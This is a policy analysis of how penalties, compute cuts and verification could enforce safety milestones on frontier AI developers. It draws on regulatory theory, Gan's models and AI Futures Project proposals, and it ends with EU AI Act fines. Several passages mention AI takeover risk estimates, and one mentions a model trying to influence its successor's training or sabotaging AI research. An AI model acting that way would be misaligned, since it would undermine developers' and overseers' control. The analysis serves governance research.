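A developer that is losing a race may take bigger risks, because caution would only confirm its defeat. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports this behaviour as its main finding, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a pacing strategy in which a firm that is behind always races. Penalties that take away time or compute could worsen the problem, because they push the developer further behind. For such a developer, better detection may do more good than a heavier penalty.

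### A three-step illustration

Suppose a developer faces a new milestone every six months, and meeting each one would cost it $1 billion in delay. The enforcer punishes half of all misses. The penalty is $0.1 billion for the first miss, $0.5 billion for the second and $3 billion for the third, counting misses that went unpunished. These figures are invented.

| Miss | Penalty if punished | Expected penalty | Expected profit from this miss | Running total |
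|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0.1 billion | $0.05 billion | $0.95 billion | $0.95 billion |
| Second | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.75 billion | $1.70 billion |
| Third | $3 billion | $1.50 billion | −$0.50 billion | $1.20 billion |

The developer does best by missing twice and then complying, which leaves it $1.7 billion ahead on average. Even if the enforcer punished every miss, the developer would save $2 billion from the first two and pay only $0.6 billion in penalties, so better detection can't deter them. When the enforcer punishes half of all misses, a penalty has to be at least $2 billion to deter a miss, and only the last penalty is that large.

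The illustration also favors the enforcer by assuming that unpunished misses still move the penalty schedule up. If the schedule moved up only after a punished miss, the developer could miss four milestones on average before it faced the $3 billion penalty. By then it would be $3.4 billion ahead.

The $3 billion penalty comes in month 18, and it deters the developer only if the race is still on. Gan cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the takeoff period would last 18 months at full speed. The project defines this period as running from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The estimate is a judgment and could be far off, but if it is roughly right, the race could be over before the third review, and the developer would have faced only the two small penalties.

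### Three repairs

The enforcer could hold reviews more often. If the gain from missing depends on how long the developer stays behind on its safety work, quarterly reviews would halve that gain to $0.5 billion per miss. The first two misses would still be profitable, but their total profit would fall from $1.7 billion to $0.7 billion, and the $3 billion penalty would arrive in month 9. With monthly reviews, even the second miss would lose money, but monthly reviews are probably unrealistic because METR took about three months to review each of Anthropic's risk reports. Every extra review also adds another chance of a false miss. If each review instead covers a separate piece of work whose delay is worth $1 billion, more frequent reviews would bring the $3 billion penalty forward without reducing the profit from the first two misses.

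Raising the first step to $2 billion would ensure that no miss was profitable. If the enforcer could punish 80 percent of misses instead of half, $1.25 billion would be enough. But a developer that was slightly late for an innocent reason would face the same loss as one that ignored the milestone. Heavier penalties might also slow the adoption of AI. In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), audits and fines increase spending on safety but reduce the profits from adopting AI. Subsidies increase both, but the regulator has to pay for them.

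A retroactive charge would raise the penalty for the developer's earlier misses. Suppose a third miss raised the penalty for all three to $3 billion each. Missing three times would no longer be profitable, but the developer could still miss twice, stop and keep its $1.7 billion profit, because only another miss would trigger the charge. The trigger has to be something the developer cannot avoid by behaving well later, such as a closing audit of the whole period. If that audit had a 50 percent chance of proving the earlier misses, the charge would have to be at least $3.4 billion to cancel that profit on average.

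By the time of a closing audit, though, the winner of the race might easily pay the charge and a loser might be bankrupt. A deposit paid in advance would reduce this problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could make its promises on AI credible, describes difficulties with such deposits. If the money is returned on a fixed schedule, the depositor can wait until it has all been repaid and then break the promise. A politically feasible deposit may be too small to matter compared with the benefits of powerful AI, and a country with such AI might be able to steal the deposit back. To support the closing audit in the illustration, an independent party would have to hold $3.4 billion from the start and release none of it until the audit was complete.

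Of the three repairs, only a larger first step works without a faster verifier or a long wait. But it removes the main attraction of a staged schedule, which is that it starts with mild consequences.

### The case for mild first steps

Two of the best-known works on enforcement nevertheless recommend starting gently. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) propose an "enforcement pyramid" in which a regulator first tries persuasion, moves up only if a firm resists, and comes back down when the firm cooperates. They call this approach tit for tat, after a strategy in game theory in which a player cooperates at first, retaliates if the other cheats, and forgives once the other cooperates again. In their example, the stages after persuasion are a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown or loss of licence, and permanent loss of the licence.

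Persuasion takes fewer resources than prosecution, and a mining inspectorate that always prosecutes will spend more time in court than in mines. Ayres and Braithwaite also think that harsh treatment can destroy goodwill. In his fieldwork on nursing homes, Braithwaite met managers who took costly steps to comply with the law even though the legal risk of ignoring it was close to zero. He concluded that treating such people as if only punishment would motivate them insults them and makes them less willing to cooperate. Friendly inspectors also learn more. Staff at mines and nursing homes would take inspectors aside and point out a danger that head office had refused to pay to fix.

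Starting gently depends on a credible threat of harsher sanctions later. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who worked at the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War. He concluded from that experience that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably comply, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* argues that regulators can be gentler when they have severe sanctions available, as long as they also have a range of lesser ones. The evidence for this is limited. A survey of 96 Australian agencies found a group that hardly ever used its enormous powers, but the data could not show whether those agencies achieved more than the others.

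The political scientist Elinor Ostrom reached a similar conclusion in *Governing the Commons* (1990), which examined communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water successfully for generations. These communities typically used graduated sanctions, ranging from insignificant fines to banishment, depending on the seriousness and context of the offence. The first penalties were surprisingly low. In a federation of irrigation associations in the Philippines, members owed an average of 39 days of sometimes dangerous work a year and turned up for about 94 percent of them. Most of the associations had little trouble collecting fines for absence.

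Ostrom's explanation is that people in these communities keep the rules as long as most others do. A small fine reminds an occasional offender of the rule and reassures everyone else that somebody is watching. A large fine on someone with an unusual problem may cause resentment and make them less willing to comply later. Repeat offenders can expect heavier sanctions. *Preventing overexploitation of common-pool resources with sanctioning* (2023) summarises an experiment by Fijnanda van Klingeren and Vincent Buskens that compared graduated with strict sanctions and found support for graduated sanctions in the long term.

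A race between AI developers meets some of the conditions behind these findings. Only a handful of developers are at the frontier, so it is clear who the rules bind, and a verifier can get to know each developer well. Many of their employees say they want more caution, which suggests that an embedded evaluator could receive the same kind of tip-offs as Braithwaite's inspectors.

The condition most clearly missing is a long shared future. Ostrom's farmers expected their grandchildren to work the same land, so they cared a great deal about their reputations. She notes that the more heavily people discount the future, the closer they come to a one-shot game, in which everyone's best strategy is to overuse the resource. Ayres and Braithwaite likewise accept that persuasion will fail in a single encounter with a firm that cares only about profit. They add that punishing every such offence would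 cost the state too much, but this matters little when there are about five firms to watch. Ostrom's communities also had no large differences in wealth or skill that could strongly divide their members. A developer far ahead of its rivals may need their goodwill much less.

Another difference is how much harm a single breach can do. Ostrom observes that full compliance may be essential when one breach can injure everyone and bring the offender a large gain. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, the temptation to break the dikes and take water was so strong, even for the guards, that all the adult men patrolled together every night. A small fine afterwards would not have brought the water back, so the village relied on constant watching.

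Mild first steps therefore suit AI milestones that fall due well before a model becomes dangerous, such as hiring an auditor or publishing a test plan. A late audit contract does little immediate harm and leaves time to escalate. If missing a milestone could mean that a dangerous model runs without adequate protection, the first penalty should already satisfy the deterrence condition. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes borrowing the buffers and stress tests that financial regulators introduced after 2008. A buffer could combine the two approaches by imposing small restrictions while a developer is still some distance from a dangerous limit.

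### Moving up the schedule

If penalties rise in steps, a developer that is 89 days late has a strong reason to finish, or claim to have finished, before a heavier penalty applies on day 90. A continuous charge avoids this by growing a little every day. In the illustration, six months of delay is worth $1 billion to the developer, or about $5.5 million a day. If the enforcer collects the charge only half the time, the charge has to be about $11 million a day. A continuous charge has no early period when delay is cheap, but setting it requires a good estimate of what each day is worth to the developer, and that value could rise quickly near the end of a race.

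A continuous charge can also become a price for being late. In Becker's analysis, a price is often acceptable, because a fine that covers the harm and the cost of enforcement deters only those offences where that total exceeds the offender's gain. Where the harm always exceeds the gain, the aim is to prevent every offence. A daily charge is therefore reasonable for a late report, but a developer should not be able to buy the right to run a dangerous model without safeguards, so the schedule needs a halt for that breach.

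Drafters also have to decide what makes a penalty grow. It can grow with the number of misses, as in the illustration, but this treats a minor delay and a concealed danger alike if both are first misses, and it gives the developer a reason to argue that several failures were one. A penalty that grows with the length of the delay works better for unfinished work. If the penalty grows with severity, the enforcer can skip stages when a miss is dangerous, although both sides will then argue about how severe the miss was.

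Severity also affects how many kinds of penalty an enforcer needs. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a regulator with only two sanctions, both suited to moderately serious offences. It cannot punish minor offences, because either sanction would seem excessive. A bold firm can also break the rules so badly that its gain exceeds any penalty the regulator can impose. Some firms ignore financial incentives altogether, so Ayres and Braithwaite want the top of the pyramid to include measures that physically stop the activity, such as revoking a licence.

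Each step can be automatic or wait for the enforcer's decision. Ayres and Braithwaite compare automatic punishment to an army that burns the bridges behind it to show that it will not retreat. Computer chips might make a commitment physically hard to reverse. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that can lock themselves into a set of rules for a fixed time. The owner could not cancel the rules, and other parties could verify the lock. To avoid gaps, the parties would renew their commitments some time before the old ones expired, so a refusal to renew would give the others early warning.

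Existing company policies are much closer to the discretionary end. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on whether they had a clear policy of halting development when their safeguards fell short. No company scored above 50 percent, and eight scored 25 percent or less. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Because the policy says "may", xAI can put off the decision until shutting down would be most expensive.

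Automatic steps have the opposite weakness, because a verifier's mistake leads directly to a penalty. One compromise is to make small, reversible steps automatic and to have a severe step take effect unless an independent panel stops it within a few days and publishes its reasons.

### Cure periods and the way back

A cure period protects a developer that is late because of an honest mistake or bad luck. The shared-resource communities are a rough precedent. Ostrom notes that people sometimes forget a work day or fall ill, and that without an acceptable way to make up for it, they may come to see the rules as unfair and obey them less.

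Developers may treat the end of the cure period as the real deadline. In the illustration, a 30-day extension is worth about $160 million, so a developer that could count on one at every review would plan to be 30 days late every time. To prevent this, a schedule could allow only one cure period a year, and only for misses the developer itself reported. It could also bar the developer from training a stronger model until it had finished the overdue work, which would remove most of the advantage of being late.

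A developer has less reason to finish the work if doing so doesn't let it recover what it lost. Ayres and Braithwaite consider forgiveness an essential part of tit for tat and argue that a second chance can bring out a firm's more responsible side. But a full reset is easy to exploit. If meeting two milestones in a row returned a developer to the bottom of the schedule, the developer in the illustration could alternate between missing two and meeting two, making $1.7 billion from every cycle of four reviews. A safer rule would restore the compute and permissions once the work was done but keep the earlier misses on the developer's record, so that its next miss would still bring the heavier penalty.

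How a developer recovers after a penalty also affects how far the penalty sets it back. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that a lab's installed compute keeps growing during a pause, so the lab reaches each later level of capability with more compute than it would otherwise have had. A developer that loses permission to train for six months may therefore make up part of the lost time afterwards. To set it back by a full six months, the schedule will have to ban training for longer than that or also limit purchases of new chips.

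### Penalties too severe to impose

Making L enormous would seem to satisfy the deterrence condition, but a penalty that large may not be imposed. Becker shows that if offenders are risk-neutral, a government can save money on policing by catching fewer of them and punishing each one more harshly. But he also notes that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high. Eighteenth-century English law prescribed the death penalty for many lesser crimes, and the courts seldom carried it out.

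The probability that a penalty is imposed (p) can fall as its size (L) rises. Suppose that an enforcer would impose a $2 billion penalty after 60 percent of misses but would be willing to impose a $20 billion penalty after only 4 percent. The expected loss is $1.2 billion with the smaller penalty and $0.8 billion with the larger one, so only the smaller penalty would deter a developer that stands to gain $1 billion from a miss.

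Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a broadcasting regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air. Closing a station is so drastic that it is politically impossible except after the most extraordinary offences, so stations can safely ignore the threat otherwise. Permanently shutting down a frontier developer would probably meet similar resistance, especially if hospitals, banks or the government relied on its models. A halt to training leaves existing services running, so it is easier to carry out and the threat of it is more credible.

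The developer's finances set another limit. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) analyses pledges by AI providers to compensate clients when their work fails. A pledge must be large enough to make up for the failures the client can't prove, but no larger than the capital the client can reach or the amount a court will enforce. Sometimes no amount meets these conditions. For example, if $1 billion is at stake and the client can prove half of all failures, the pledge must be at least $2 billion, but the provider may have only $1.5 billion that a court could seize.

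Some developers may be close to that position despite their size. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes many frontier companies as startups with large revenues and enormous losses, and argues that the struggle to survive makes them take even less care over rare disasters. A company that expects to fail unless it releases its next model has little reason to fear a fine it would pay only if it survived, but losing compute or permission to train would affect it immediately.

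Even a penalty the developer can afford may shrink after a miss, because both sides then have reasons to negotiate. Baldwin and Black (2008) note in *Really responsive regulation* that extensive studies examine how inspectors try to negotiate compliance once they are on site. An enforcer mainly wants the safety work finished, and punishing the developer doesn't finish it. Suppose a developer facing the $3 billion penalty offers to complete the work within 60 days and pay $0.4 billion. The enforcer may well accept, since the alternative is a long dispute over a penalty that might not survive an appeal. But if developers expect that deal, L is $0.4 billion rather than $3 billion, and even the third miss is profitable.

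Developers can also profit from delay. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss a model by Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin in which firms delay complying even with rules that are cheap to follow, because negotiating postpones the cost and may win concessions. Firms lose the incentive to hold out if penalties and inspections keep increasing during the talks. An AI schedule could likewise keep its daily charges and training limits in force until the parties sign an agreement. It could also forbid any settlement smaller than the developer's estimated gain from the miss.

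A developer can revise its own voluntary commitments without negotiating with anyone. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with the required safety procedures. According to *Silent Revision*, a later revision dropped the commitment to delete a model's weights. Anthropic announced that it was removing hard unilateral commitments in general but did not mention that one. The company described its aim as "more realistic unilateral commitments", which may be a fair account of what it could achieve alone. Still, penalties do little to deter a developer that can rewrite them before they apply.

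## Cutting the compute available for frontier development

A developer that misses a safety milestone gains mainly time, and losing compute would slow it down. Most existing proposals would limit all frontier developers at once, whether or not any had missed a milestone, but they address the practical questions a penalty would also raise: what to cut, who checks the cut, and what happens to the freed compute.

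A cut to a developer's total compute is the simplest to check, because an enforcer only has to count chips, but it may do little to slow the developer. In the economist Gan's baseline scenario, a developer at full speed puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research (building stronger models), 45 percent into serving customers and 5 percent into safety research. If an enforcer took away half of the total, the developer could keep all its capability research going by dropping its customers and its safety work. A cut meant to slow development therefore has to apply to capability research specifically, which requires someone to check what the chips are used for.

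### The AI Futures Project's four options

The AI Futures Project published its four options for pacing US developers in August 2026. It called them tentative and said it had spent most of a week on them. It would introduce them in order of difficulty, but recommends choosing only one of the second and third. It is confident that strict pacing should begin around the time AI fully automates software engineering, a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. Team members' median forecasts for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030.

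The first option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could require companies to spend all their compute on inference (running finished models) for outside customers. Auditing this would be fairly simple, because any frontier training would be a breach. Some progress would continue during a pause, since companies could stockpile training data for later and human engineers could keep making models cheaper to run. The AI Futures Project sees the pause as a stopgap until there are rules that would let training resume.

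The second option sets minimum shares of compute for two uses, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research. That leaves at most 5 percent for building stronger models. A company could get around the customer minimum by paying an outside firm to generate training data with its models, or by training on records of how customers use them. The proposal would ban both practices.

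The safety floor relies on publication because safety and capability research are hard to tell apart and much work mixes the two. Companies would have to publish the results and code from research using the compute reserved under the floor, with approved exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. But a company might keep its best code out of safety experiments to avoid leaking it, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real models. As an alternative, the AI Futures Project suggests letting the research stay private while auditors confirm that it concerns safety and estimate how much it would improve the company's models.

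Under the third option, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. This would make a developer's research less productive without reducing its compute. It would also delay the point at which an AI could sabotage the research or train the next model to share its goals. The rule would have a large effect only if AI dramatically speeds up research, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept it.

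Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post added that it would be hard to tell when a model's training ends. For instance, a developer could keep updating an old model and claim that its training ended on the original date. The commenter also worried that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on whether the models were behaving as intended.

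The fourth option is a risk ceiling. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would combine their estimates using the same weights for every company. The example limit of about 1 percent per company per month is based on the assumption that a full-speed race would carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that a ceiling could reduce this to about 40 percent. A 40 percent chance corresponds to a total hazard of 0.51 (1 − e^(−0.51) = 0.40), which is about 0.95 percent per company per month when spread over three companies and 18 months. If the slower pace stretched the period to 30 months, the average would have to fall to about 0.57 percent.

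Even the lower figure is very high by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project points out that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It nonetheless regards a well-run risk ceiling as the best of the four options, because a developer can comply by making its work safer as well as by slowing down. For example, a company that caught its model trying to influence the training of a successor could lower its estimated risk by withdrawing the model, but this would not help it meet a compute floor.

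### Limits that respond to results

Parts of these proposals would change as evidence comes in. The safety floor would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies effectively used all of it for capabilities. Regulators would revise the publication rules until the research produced safety progress without too much capability progress, and then raise the floor to perhaps 25 percent. They would also adjust both floors according to how fast frontier models were improving, using a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

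The nine-month lag doesn't depend on results, although a more complicated version would cap the measured capability of the models used for research and raise the cap over time. A risk ceiling depends on results the most, since a developer could move faster whenever the assessors found good evidence that this was safe.

Unlike a consequence schedule, these adjustments follow the state of the technology and would bind careful and careless developers equally. A regulator could convert them into penalties by linking each company's limits to its own record. To use invented figures, a company might normally be free to spend half its compute on capability research, but only a quarter after one missed milestone and 5 percent after two. The AI Futures Project values compute rules partly because a government cannot easily use them against a company it dislikes if they apply equally to everyone. Individual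 penalties would lose that protection, since a fair result would depend on whoever decides that a company missed its milestone.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed a looser arrangement in 2026 that does begin with a trigger. It recommends that CAISI, the federal centre that tests frontier models, write guidelines with thresholds for unacceptable risk from automated AI research. Crossing a threshold would trigger "consideration" of moving compute and researchers to serving customers, developing new applications, safety research, or defences such as better cybersecurity. The guidelines would also include a plan for keeping the companies commercially viable.

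The institute gives several examples of possible thresholds without endorsing any of them:

- models improving faster than a set rate;
- an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption;
- an AI system helping to design and make an effective biological weapon for less than a set cost;
- incidents of misaligned behaviour that together cause a set amount of harm.

These are mostly capability thresholds, not safety milestones. The proposal has no percentages, dates or penalties, and the institute says it isn't asking companies to commit to particular guidelines. It also doesn't think the automation of AI research currently justifies moving resources. Waiting for a trigger avoids slowing useful work because of a danger that may never appear. But the institute describes a scenario in which large jumps in capability happen every week or even every day, and a process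 that starts with considering whether to act could then easily finish too late.

### Who checks where the compute goes

Both organisations think that existing methods could be enough for limits within the United States. The AI Futures Project would give outside or government auditors roughly the same access as a privileged employee. It thinks that, if penalties were harsh, interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute. The Institute for Progress thinks that the threat of legal action may already make domestic enforcement possible.

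Technical checks are less mature. The institute reports that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on verifying how others use AI chips. One method is to meter a data centre's electricity, because training usually draws more power than inference, in large, coordinated peaks. It is unclear whether this would work against a developer that deliberately disguised its training. Another method is to rerun a small random sample of a data centre's work and compare the results, much as tax authorities audit a few returns to deter cheating on the rest.

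A power meter might show that a data centre was not training a model, but it would not show whether the data centre was serving customers or running AI systems that do research for their own developer, because both run as inference. To tell these apart, an auditor needs to know who requested the work. To enforce a separate limit on capability research, the auditor also has to understand what the work was for.

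A developer could withdraw the necessary access when it most wants to hide something. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that a company granting access voluntarily, as Anthropic does to METR, could cooperate while the findings had no consequences for it, then restrict access once an audit threatened to limit its training. A compute schedule could count withdrawing access as a missed milestone in itself.

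### The arithmetic of a cut

A developer whose compute is growing fast soon regains what it loses to a one-off cut. If its compute doubles every six months and an enforcer halves it, the developer is back at its old level six months later. It still has only half the compute it would otherwise have had, and it stays six months behind for as long as growth continues at the same rate.

The effect on research is smaller. Gan's scenario assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so halving compute would reduce speed by about 29 percent (√0.5 ≈ 0.71). If speed were proportional to compute, it would fall by 50 percent.

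Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, turns this into a delay. The paper models the takeoff period, which starts at the Automated Coder and lasts 18 months at full speed. If a developer reduces the share of compute it spends on capability research from x₀ to x at the start and keeps it there, the new length T in months follows from:

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(x₀/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

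The twelves appear because compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every twelve. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent makes the right-hand side 1 + 1.414 × 1.828, or about 3.59, so T is 22.1 months. Losing half its research compute thus delays the developer by only 4.1 months, because it reaches the later and harder stages with more chips than it would have had at full speed.

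The table applies the same formula to other cuts.

| Share left for capability research | Size of the cut | Immediate fall in research speed | Time for research compute to regain its old level | Length of the takeoff period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | None | None | None | 18 months |
| 45 percent | A tenth | 5 percent | 0.9 months | 18.6 months |
| 25 percent | A half | 29 percent | 6 months | 22.1 months |
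| 10 percent | Four-fifths | 55 percent | 13.9 months | 28.2 months |
| 5 percent | Nine-tenths | 68 percent | 19.9 months | 33.1 months |

The AI Futures Project's floors of 70 and 25 percent would leave 5 percent of compute for capability research, as in the bottom row. But the project assumes that published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, which moves the result up a row. On these assumptions, this effect shortens the delay by about five months.

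Temporary cuts cause much shorter delays. If an enforcer halved a developer's research compute for the first six months of the takeoff period and then restored it, the same model gives a total of about 18.7 months, a delay of roughly three weeks. A six-month halving that began in month 12 would cause a delay of about six weeks. The later cut has more effect because it removes more compute, but both delays are far shorter than the six months the penalty lasts.

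These figures show how large a compute penalty must be to satisfy the deterrence condition. Suppose a developer can save three months by skipping a piece of safety work, and values every month equally. An enforcer that punished every miss would have to cut research compute permanently by about 40 percent at the start of the takeoff period to cancel that gain. If it punished only half of all misses, each penalty would have to delay the developer by six months, which requires a permanent cut of about 63 percent. A first step of 10 percent would delay the developer by only about 18 days, which is too little to deter it but could serve as a warning.

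### Where the freed compute goes

A developer allowed to serve customers with the freed compute loses development time but still earns revenue. That makes the penalty easier to bear, and probably easier for a government to impose, since data centres stay open and customers keep their services. Leaving the chips idle would hurt the developer more, but it carries a different risk. The AI Futures Project warns that under an international agreement, a large stock of compute kept away from capability research could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended.

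According to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, one frontier developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. A 70 percent customer floor would therefore require that developer to raise customers' share from at most 27 percent to 70 percent. There may be enough demand for this, since Gan cites a filing in which Anthropic states that demand for its compute has historically exceeded what it had available. But Anthropic also warns in the filing that if its needs changed, its infrastructure might be poorly suited to them, which could happen with data centres built for training.

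A regulator that wants more safety research also has to decide whether to take the compute for it from customers or from capability research. Only taking it from capability research delays new capabilities. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each more dangerous model arrives, but the developer also runs each intermediate model for longer. Customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that would become available once capability research was finished.

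Gan finds that taking the compute from capability research sacrifices less value than taking it from customers, unless customers' services improve by more than about 34 percent when the takeoff period ends. In one version, customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the takeoff period, and the developer does more of its safety work early so that the work protects more of what follows. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent with a lower starting estimate.

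A penalty's deterrent effect matters as well as its cost. Taking compute from customers would reduce the revenue of a developer racing its rivals but not its lead, so it would be a weak penalty for a missed milestone even if it were the cheapest way to pay for safety research.

### Promising both a ceiling and a deadline

A regulator that slows development may want to promise both that the danger will stay below a ceiling and that the delay will not be long enough for foreign developers to take the lead. Gan's paper on risk ceilings and deadlines analyzes when the regulator can keep both promises. The paper's model has three main relationships.

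The first is that the speed of capability progress equals the current model's research productivity multiplied by the square root of the compute spent on capability research. Stronger models do research faster, so progress accelerates. In the scenario, a developer at full speed takes 15 months to cover the first half of the capability range and three months to cover the second.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that protects against every later model. This stock grows faster when a developer uses more compute for safety research, but with strongly diminishing returns. Raising safety research from the usual 5 percent of a developer's compute to 100 percent, a twentyfold increase, makes the stock grow only 2.74 times as fast.

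Capability and knowledge together determine the monthly danger:

danger = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing × speed) × e^(−S)

The first term in the brackets grows with the time a developer spends at each level of capability. The second depends on how far capability advances, so its total is the same at any speed. A slower pace therefore increases total danger unless the extra time produces enough safety knowledge to compensate.

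The scenario's ceiling is 4.9 percent a month for three companies combined, or about 1.6 percent each, and its deadline allows no level of capability to arrive more than 12 months late. To bring the final model's danger down by the required factor of about 57, the developer needs knowledge of at least ln 57, or about 4.05. If it spent all its compute on safety research, it could gain at most 0.236 a month at the productivity that Gan fits to the AI Futures Project's judgments. If the true productivity is a times that value, the work takes at least:

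4.05 / (0.236 × a) ≈ 17.2 / a months

The developer has 30 months, 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay, so it can't finish in time if a is below 17.2/30, or about 0.57. A joint guarantee therefore needs a lower bound on how productive safety research is. If research might be almost useless, the required time has no limit, and the regulator will have to break one promise or the other whatever rule it chooses. Nobody has yet measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, so a regulator has no solid basis for such a bound.

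Productivity above 0.57 is necessary but not sufficient, because the developer also needs compute to build the models. Gan therefore examines a plan called "learn-then-replay", in which the developer stops capability research for 12 months and puts all its compute into safety research. By then its total compute has quadrupled, so it can repeat its original research path with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent. It uses the rest for safety.

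This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, the paper doesn't settle whether any plan could. At 0.69 the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent for full-speed development at the fitted productivity. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of their services over five years and all of it over the first two, because they receive nothing until month 30.

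Better evidence would reduce the services lost by keeping the promises. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted value, a plan with 7.5 months of initial learning would meet both promises and lose 4.1 percent of five-year services. The chance of catastrophe would again be about 8 percent.

The monthly ceiling alone does little to limit the total risk. A developer that stayed at 4.9 percent for all 30 months would accumulate a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than in the full-speed case. The plans are safer because they keep the monthly risk far below the ceiling for most of the period.

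### Which rule reduces the danger most

Gan also compares the AI Futures Project's options, along with two variants, by adjusting each rule to delay development by up to a year. The exception is a safety floor that takes compute only from customers, which causes no delay. The settings therefore differ from the AI Futures Project's examples. In the main scenario, for instance, the lag on research models is 21 months instead of nine. The table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A minus sign means the rule raises the chance.

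| Rule | Main scenario | Safety research half as productive | Safety research three times as productive by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 58.6 | 34.7 | 63.2 |
| Pause, with freed research compute going to safety | 54.8 | 35.0 | 55.3 |
| Safety floor taken from customers | 29.1 | 14.9 | 35.9 |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 12.3 | 8.2 | 13.4 |
| Risk ceiling | 10.5 | −20.8 | 65.0 |
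| Lag on models used for research | 6.8 | −6.4 | 18.9 |

The two pauses are equally long, but in the main scenario one produces more than four times the benefit of the other, almost entirely because of where the freed compute goes. A penalty that only halted capability research and sent the chips to customers would lose most of the available benefit. Also requiring the developer to spend the freed compute on its overdue safety work would reduce the danger and help it finish that work.

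In the main scenario, the risk ceiling has no effect until month 13, when a full-speed developer would first exceed it, so the extra safety research comes too late to protect much of the period. If the research is also unproductive, the developer must proceed slowly just below the ceiling for many months, and the small monthly risks add up to more than the original danger.

The AI Futures Project, by contrast, argues that extra time is worth more later, when stronger models can help with safety research, and that fixed compute shares gain most of theirs while models are still relatively weak. The last column supports that argument, since the risk ceiling does slightly better than every other rule if safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period. The choice between early and late limits thus depends heavily on how much AI will speed up safety research, which is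 also unknown.

These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments and on inputs, such as the square-root rule, that Gan chose for illustration, so none of them is a forecast. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers found median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for catastrophic outcomes. The model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period and that developers comply. It can therefore be used to estimate what a rule would achieve if everyone followed it, but not whether the threat of a compute cut would make developers follow it.

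### What exists today

No AI law, company policy or agreement described here lets an outside body cut a developer's compute because it missed a safety milestone. The closest equivalents are promises by developers such as Magic and G42 to halt their own development if their protections are not ready. OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by 2023 to safety over four years. This resembled a compute floor, but nobody outside OpenAI could impose a consequence if the company fell short. Gan observes that the White House Accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development.

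The AI Futures Project recommends that the government and companies test its options before they are needed, starting with a safety floor of 5 to 20 percent. It considers this the most directly useful pilot and says it is needed early because the details of the publication rules still have to be worked out.

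## Enforcement by law and by contract

A developer can rewrite its own safety policy but not a statute. As of December 2026, the European Union and California have laws in force that require frontier developers to manage severe risks and allow fines if they don't. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws cuts a developer's compute or attaches consequences to a series of dated milestones. They mostly set a maximum fine and let an official or a court choose the amount. Contracts could impose other consequences, such as a loss of funding or compute, but only on companies that agree to them.

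### What the laws require

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, separately from the products that companies build with them. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every model provider must document its model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, offensive hacking and loss of control.

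The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. *Article 101*, in the Commission's consolidated text, allows it to fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, but the article sets no scale of fines for repeat breaches. The same maximum applies to a provider that withholds information or refuses access to a model for testing.

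Article 99 covers AI systems (the products built on models), and national authorities enforce most of it. Its maximum fines are 7 percent of turnover or €35 million for banned practices, 3 percent or €15 million for most other breaches, and 1 percent or €7.5 million for supplying misleading information.

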